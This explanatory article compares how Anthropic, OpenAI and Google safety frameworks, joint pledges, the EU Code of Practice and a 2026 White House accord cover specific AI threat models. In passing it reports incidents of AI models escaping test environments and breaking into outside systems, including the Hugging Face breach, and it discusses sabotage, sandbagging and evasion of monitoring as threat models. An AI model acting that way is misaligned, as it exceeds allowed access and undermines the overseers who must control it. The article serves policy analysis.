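# Which serious AI threat models no current industry commitment covers

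## What does it mean for a commitment to cover an AI threat model?

AI companies and governments have made many promises about catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These promises appear in companies' own policies, in pledges signed by several companies, and in law. Researchers have described many ways frontier models could cause mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Determining which of these dangers the promises cover takes some care, because a policy can mention a danger without obliging anyone to act on it.

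### Threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a specific serious harm, naming the actor, the means and the result. Usage varies a little. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes threat models in its risk policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses the term for plausible pathways to catastrophic harm in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of company policies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the EU's AI Act, uses "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also cautions that the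 word "threat" implies someone who threatens, and some AI risks have no such person. For those risks, the account has to show whose ordinary decisions together cause the harm.

"Cyber" is a topic that includes many possible threat models. In one, a criminal group with modest skills (the actor) finds an AI model that can discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them (the capability). The group reaches the model through an ordinary paid account, with prompts that defeat its safeguards (the access). It uses the attacks against the control systems of a regional power grid (the action) and causes a blackout long enough to kill hospital patients and stop water pumps (the harm).

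Changing one link in a threat model can change which commitment is relevant. If a group uses a paid account, the company can screen its requests and ban it. If the group has stolen the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, it can run the model on its own machines without the company's screening, and only better security before the theft would have helped. If the actor is the model itself, working inside the company's own network, there is no customer to ban. All three cases fall under "cyber", and a policy could deal well with one of them and ignore the other two.

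A commitment that addresses only a capability may not cover the threat model either. Chin treats a model's offensive cyber skill as a hazard, an attack as the event that releases it, and damaged infrastructure as the consequence, and notes that the same skill can strengthen defences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) criticises company policies for setting limits on what models can do rather than on the actual risk, and argues that an analysis of capabilities often misses how attackers behave, which targets they choose and the precise path to harm. It proposes breaking a scenario into measurable steps and estimating a number for each. This can expose a bottleneck, a single capability that opens up the whole path and is therefore a good place for a safeguard.

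### Who can enforce a commitment

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it finds, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one. Each company writes and applies its own framework, and can rewrite it. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company. Anthropic issued five versions of the framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Outsiders who think a company has broken its framework can say so publicly, but the framework gives them no power to compel the company to do anything.

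Companies also make joint pledges, in front of one another. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. Signatories promise, among other things, to publish frameworks. The pledge is voluntary, so a signatory that breaks it risks damage to its reputation but not a fine.

Government bodies can enforce commitments that the law requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. This makes a company's own promise a legal duty, though the company still sets its own thresholds. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls took effect on 2 August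 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Code of Practice is hard to classify as either a pledge or a law. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act. If a developer of the most advanced models declines to sign, it must still meet its duties under the Act and show compliance some other way. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

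### The coverage test

Existing reviews tend to grade whole documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, credits one provider with publishing threat scenarios for every risk domain and recommends more detail on causal pathways so that experts can scrutinise them. Such grades are useful, but a company can get a good one without addressing a particular danger. This reference uses its own coverage test, which no company or regulator uses. The test consists of five questions about a commitment, applied to one threat model at a time.

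1. Does the text name the harm? It has to describe the outcome, or a chain of events that plainly ends there. A heading such as "cyber" is too little.
2. Is there an observable trigger? Some event or measurement must switch the duty on. Most frameworks use a capability threshold, a level of ability which, once a model reaches it, calls for stronger safeguards. An incident or a planned release can also serve.
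3. Does the trigger require a stated action? Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the usual form as an "if-then commitment": if a model can meaningfully help novices to make such weapons, then the developer adds specified protections. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" leaves the second half nearly empty.
4. Does the duty apply at the moment the danger arises? OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two thresholds that show the difference. At "High", most safeguards fall due by release, with security controls due earlier. At "Critical", safeguards fall due during development, whether or not the company plans a release.
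5. Can an outsider tell whether the company kept the promise? The outsider may be a regulator, an auditor or the public, so long as the company does not control the verdict.

Timing is a separate check because a company could satisfy the first three and still have no obligation on the day the harm happens. The last check is needed because a company could otherwise break its promise without anyone outside noticing.

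Checking a commitment against a threat model has four possible results. The threat model is *covered* when the commitment passes every check. It is *partly covered* when the text names the harm and attaches some duty to it, but fails or only half passes another check. It is *named only* when the text mentions the harm but attaches no duty to it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came close to this on cyber operations, which it listed as under assessment but gave no threshold. The threat model is *absent* when the text does not mention the harm, even if a safeguard meant for something else reduces it. The same threat model can therefore be absent from a company's framework and partly covered by a law.

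A fair objection to the test is that it favours specific promises, when flexible duties may well stay useful for longer in such a fast-moving field. Anthropic used to list the controls it would require at future capability levels. It found those lists too rigid and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. But it is harder to hold a developer to a flexible duty, as Anthropic concedes when it writes that one actor's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

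### A worked example: chemical and biological weapons

Help with making weapons is among the best-developed threat models in the field, so it is a favourable case for the test. The first row of the table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy deals with "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and then deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold specifies the actor, the capability, the action and the harm. The remaining link, access, appears in the same row's recommendations for the industry, which mention both use of the product and theft of the weights, so the policy easily passes the first check.

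Testers can also check whether a model has reached the threshold. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how people perform a task with and without a model's help. METR reports that Anthropic ran such trials with novices for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. But Anthropic does not define "significantly" with a number, and it judges for itself whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI's equivalent threshold is a little more precise because it specifies the baseline, a novice with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The commitment seems to pass on this point, with a reservation that matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the protections are already running and the promise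 is to keep them.

The row passes the third check, which requires a concrete action but not a particular outcome. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3 protections", named after the company's AI Safety Levels. These include classifiers (automated filters that screen for dangerous exchanges) at least as robust as the company's first version, access controls for trusted users exempt from those filters, and continual attempts to find ways around the safeguards, through staged attacks and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. The specifics may change, but the measures must remain at least as robust. Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, which requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it says it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

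The timing also matches, because the danger exists while novices can use the model, and a duty to maintain protections runs for the same period. Theft could start the danger before release. To prevent theft, the row recommends the modest standard of precautions against opportunistic thieves.

The case is weaker on the fifth check. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the safeguards on the models in scope and discusses how effective they are. It may redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or for public safety, and it says it will disclose that each redaction exists. Full outside review is automatic only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. A heavily redacted report on a model well past the biological threshold would not trigger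 the requirement if the model had not also passed the AI research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, which may be private, and the company says it is working toward regular public reviews. A third party also checks compliance with procedure about once a year, but does not assess results.

Outsiders can learn something about the filters by attacking them through the public product, but they cannot easily establish whether today's filters are as robust as the first ones, or who holds an exemption. On the policy alone, then, the threat model is partly covered, though only just short of covered. The Code of Practice narrows the gap for its signatories, including Anthropic, by calling for independent external evaluations of this risk, unless the model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

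### Coverage and safety

Passing the test would not make a model safe. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well company frameworks work in practice. There are few outside assessments of compliance, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard external audit exists. Companies fulfilled an earlier set of voluntary commitments unevenly. Even if a company does everything it promised, the safeguard may fail. For example, users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

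A danger that no commitment covers may be very unlikely, or may depend on abilities that models do not yet have. Chin maps several paths to catastrophe but deliberately assigns no probabilities to them. Developers may also be the wrong people to manage some dangers. Chin observes that many of the risks lie outside developers' control, and that when a risk comes from AI being useful for a wide range of work, most of the remedy has to come later, in how society adapts to it. A company could reasonably leave such a risk out of its commitments, but only if somebody else has taken responsibility for managing it.

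### The five threat models

The comparison concentrates on five threat models, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the test.

- Internal deployment: a company uses a model in its own work before or without public release, and the model, through misalignment (pursuing aims or behaving in ways that its developers did not intend), weakens safety systems and so leaves openings for a successor to exploit, one of the pathways in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).
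- Theft of model weights: a criminal group or a state copies a model's weights, runs the model on its own hardware and strips out the safeguards.
- Collusion between AI systems: systems that ought to work separately, or to check one another, coordinate against the interests of the people they serve or who oversee them.
- The use of AI to seize power: a small group in a company or a government uses AI systems that obey it to take control of a state, without the many human helpers that a coup has usually needed.
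- Gradual disempowerment: people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, with no attacker and no single decisive event.

Filters that screen customers are the main safeguard in the weapons example. They would do little against any of these five dangers, because someone who steals the model can remove them and the other dangers don't require a hostile customer.

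## Which threat models do the companies' own safety policies cover?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share much of their vocabulary but only partly cover the same threats. All three set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. All three also address misalignment, though in quite different terms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not. Only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation.

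### The documents and what they count as a catastrophe

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, dates from 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI has two documents, the first of which, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and is for regulators. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" and said the new document applies the relevant parts of it to particular legal duties.

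The companies disagree on how bad an outcome has to be before their frameworks apply. Anthropic's applies to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework starts far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. A blackout that killed three hundred hospital patients and cost $20 billion would count under the Frontier Governance Framework but not the Preparedness Framework. Google puts no number on "severe" harm, but in April it added a lower class of thresholds for harm that is "significant" without being severe.

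| Harm | Anthropic, policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google, framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds: known weapons and new ones | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers | One threshold, plus a lower one for smaller attacks |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under research | Named, without tiers of their own | Inside the same thresholds |
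| Cyberattack | None | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers | One threshold |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical thresholds | Part of "loss of control" | Two thresholds |
| Misalignment | One threshold | Mostly under research | Three tiers, largely exploratory | One lower-level threshold |
| Manipulation | None | Removed in April 2025 | Named, without tiers | One exploratory threshold |

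An entry in the table means only that the company has named the harm in its policy and, in most cells, described a level of capability. The actions attached to those levels vary widely. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, attaches no particular safeguard to any of its tiers. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

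### Weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, separate from its threshold for known ones. A model crosses it when it could enable a well-funded team to design and release a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, by replacing one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from top programmes. The company promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations on early detection and response.

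OpenAI makes a much stronger commitment at its comparable threshold, "Critical". It promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the full engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

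Google's threshold for severe harm concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors", so it does not clearly cover a well-funded team designing a new pathogen. Google promises to develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the risk is now acceptable. It also promises to release the model only after an internal governance body agrees. Google may not choose the safeguards until a model reaches the threshold, because it does not think it can always foresee what will be appropriate.

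All three companies give nuclear weapons less attention. OpenAI moved them from its main list to its research list in 2025, arguing that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material.

The companies differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or that automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Such a model needs security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or can invent and carry out new attack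 strategies when given a general goal. OpenAI's policy again calls for a halt at this level. Google's threshold is a single sentence, which covers models that help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. It specifies no attacker, target or skill, so an outsider could hardly tell whether a given model had crossed it.

The table in Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks, though the older version 2.2 listed cyber operations as under assessment. Anthropic treats the policy's threat models as a minimum for its Risk Reports, so it can analyse others there, and it says that its Usage Policy and other work deal with risks beyond the catastrophic ones. But the table does not require Anthropic to take any precautions against, for example, a criminal group using a paid account to attack a power grid. On the coverage test, cyberattacks are absent from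 Anthropic's policy and partly covered by OpenAI's.

### Automated AI research

The companies track faster research because, although it harms nobody directly, it could bring on the other dangers before safeguards and oversight catch up. Each company measures it differently, and these differences determine which would have to act first.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. The new speed must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed more than doubles a year's growth. If the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms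 each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows 9 times. At double speed, two such years fit into one, and the scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it has been difficult to apply. The July version clarifies that Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue instead of accelerating. That is defensible, but it means the company could come to depend very heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold, as long as AI could not completely replace the human staff.

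OpenAI has two thresholds for models that speed up AI research. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI requires only security controls at this level. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development. Google also has two levels. A model reaches the first if its use leads to AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, and the second if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

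Under these definitions, a model that doubled the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. However, crossing Anthropic's threshold has a milder consequence, because it does not by itself require the company to stop.

### Misalignment

Anthropic's policy covers sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threat comes from AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act alone and to deceive. For now, Anthropic expects this to matter most inside AI companies, where a model might influence how developers train its successors or judge their safety. Anthropic promises to report on its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument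 that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but has gone unnoticed is very unlikely. Its limitations section lists ways these claims could be wrong, including that covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes or that models might recognise tests more often. The report usefully gives critics a detailed argument to challenge. But if the argument failed to show that the risk was low, the policy would leave the chief executive and the Responsible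 Scaling Officer to decide what to do next.

Most of OpenAI's work on misalignment falls under what its Preparedness Framework calls research categories. These include long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and measurements for these categories, but lists only "potential" responses. Its firm requirement is that a model that reaches High in cybersecurity must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, observes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers this requirement, so a model that was High only in biology would not. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model, but only as a potential response.

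The Frontier Governance Framework is more direct, with a three-tier "loss of control" category. A model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). It reaches the third if it can work alone for long periods so stealthily that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI improving itself.

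Google's threshold combines two abilities, situational awareness (discovering and using details of the model's own setting) and stealth (getting around basic oversight). A model reaches it when both are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from sensitive internal uses, and adds safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. This is probably the most cautious of the three triggers in form, because it applies whenever Google can't rule the danger out. The required action is less definite, since Google decides what counts as unacceptable.

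### Manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. But OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead address the risk through its Model Spec (the document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

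Google does set a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. It grants that this harm would develop more slowly than the others in its framework and that society has defences against it, and argues on those grounds against very costly security for the model's weights. OpenAI left the risk out altogether. Its criteria for tracking a risk include that the harm be immediate or irremediable. The two companies view the danger fairly similarly but disagree about whether it belongs in a safety framework.

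A year later, manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which mentions influence operations and election interference. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements, and its view of the risk seems not to have changed much. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing beforehand. The framework sets no tiers for manipulation, so it has no trigger for action. OpenAI's coverage is close to "named only", but the risk counts as partly covered because Google has an exploratory threshold for it.

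### What Anthropic promises to do alone

The largest change to any of these policies came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0. The first version, from 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran safety procedures. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

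Version 3 of Anthropic's policy splits the old promise into two parts. For each threshold, a table lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, and the measures it believes every frontier developer should take. Anthropic will use these recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plans for known weapons and for misalignment nearly match its recommendations for developers, because it expects to meet those recommendations. The two differ more at the more dangerous thresholds. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to more widely apply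 protections about as strong as its current ones, and it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation.

The gap is wider still for automated AI research. There the recommendation extends to attackers with the backing of leading states and to malicious insiders, up to and including the company's chief executive. It also asks for a strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's plan for itself consists of

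- ambitious research projects on security
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble
- systematic assessments of how its models behave
- internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public reward programme does
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review.

These are all actions, whereas the recommendation describes a result. Anthropic could complete everything on its list and still be unable to argue that its models were safe by its own standard, and the policy would not require it to stop.

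Anthropic defends the change as an answer to a collective action problem. It argues that society should be concerned with the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both dependent on evidence about its competitors. After readers found the first text unclear, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

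Critics mainly object that Anthropic's rewritten policy leaves the company free to pause but does not commit it to pausing. Part of the dispute is whether the company ever firmly promised to do so. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, which predates the rewrite, had already called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading because the text did not strictly require a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an early advocate of such policies, lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". The hope was partly that regulators would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum if political will grew. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied to the essay with an earlier description of such commitments, which included the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The reader conceded that this did not explicitly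 mention pausing unilaterally, but thought it would be odd to read in an exception for when other companies do not delay.

The critics have the stronger argument. Whatever the advocates hoped for, Anthropic itself described version 2.0 as keeping a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and that description included no condition about competitors. The timing also favors the critics. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds for automated AI research, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. This doesn't prove motive, but the company dropped the stricter rule at about the point where the rule might have begun to restrict it.

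Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap alongside its policy, listing public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against reward programmes run between April and September.

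Anthropic has also slowed down, though no rule required it to. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on risks can keep up. On 30 November the company went further. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Lotz reported a delay in training as well in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

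These steps suggest that a company will sometimes hold something back without a binding promise, but they are not yet commitments under the coverage test. A company that has published no conditions for starting or ending a voluntary delay can end it whenever it chooses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the steps first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, and also describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

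### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI kept the kind of clause that Anthropic dropped, and it was tested in August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Separately, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra, put its largest training run on hold and suspended one kind of training for about two weeks. OpenAI also said that its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

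Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first to do so, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The halt clause therefore had some effect. Astra's abilities set off a measurable trigger, and OpenAI stopped for a while and announced new protections, despite the real delay to its schedule. Outsiders could follow the sequence as it happened, which most frameworks do not allow.

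The episode also exposed a weakness in the clause. Development must stop only until OpenAI itself has set a standard of protection for Critical models. In 2025 the company left that standard blank, saying it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in September 2026 it was still judging Astra under the 2025 version. It therefore wrote the condition for resuming work when a finished or nearly finished model was on hold, and the commercial pressure to make the condition easy to meet was strongest. The new safeguards may be good, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known in advance what the promise would require. The company's leadership may also reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

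Google has no equivalent clause. For models that could help attackers, it requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but not before internal use or further development. It requires security for the weights before further development as well, but may accept less than its recommended level if it judges the security adequate.

### Other developers

In 2025, other large American companies published frameworks that listed fewer threats or weighted them differently. Meta's covered two areas, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's added automated AI research to those two, and Microsoft's added a similar category, advanced autonomy. xAI, which makes the Grok models, divided its policy between malicious use and loss of control. Nvidia included manipulation and unlawful discrimination on a large scale, which hardly appears in the other frameworks. In December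 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, none of them a leading Chinese developer.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. With so many criteria, a gap such as Anthropic's missing row for cyberattacks may barely lower the total score.

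## What do joint pledges and laws add?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, so it matters whether anything outside the company holds it to its promises. Joint pledges add a public promise made alongside competitors, and laws add a government body that can investigate and impose fines. In the United States, both mostly leave each company to choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The EU also leaves companies much of that choice, but it gives them a longer list of dangers to consider and a regulator that can disagree with their conclusions.

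### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined over the next year. They promised to test new systems before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to share information about risks. The commitments set no level of danger that would require a company to do more. A company that tested a model, found a serious problem and released the model anyway could argue that it had kept its commitments.

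The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, partly address this problem. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below them. This is the strongest promise in any of the joint pledges, but each company chooses which harms to cover and where to set the thresholds, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken its commitments.

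Anthropic signed in Seoul. In its policy since February 2026, it says it cannot commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry, which is hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise to stop. Anthropic could reply that it was always free to set its own thresholds, and no one has the authority to settle the matter. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also signed, but METR's December 2025 count of company frameworks included no leading Chinese developer.

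### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six American companies signed a pledge with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026), so the pledge applies to today's models. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, and Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026).

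The accord is very short, at under 400 words by the count in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms almost in full. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
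2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

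The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law.

The accord lists biosecurity and chemical threats only as topics. It does not describe an epidemic or any other outcome, and it sets no level of ability at which a company must add protections, so for weapons it fails the first two checks of the coverage test. The clause on hacking does better because it describes an event, in which a model gets into a system it was not supposed to enter. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the wording to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The accord's controls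 apply during both training and deployment, and an outsider is supposed to check them, so the accord partly covers this danger. Its four layers do not mention stolen weights, collusion between AI systems, the use of AI to seize power, or a gradual loss of human influence.

Deutscher notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the signatories had adopted several of the accord's measures before they signed, and that the leading companies' guardrails do not always work. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The external audit is probably the most valuable of the four layers, since a company whose controls have failed in this way is not the best judge of whether they now work.

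The accord contains no penalties or new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

For two months, the accord also had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

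| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Basic company standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | A compliance review by a committee of independent directors |

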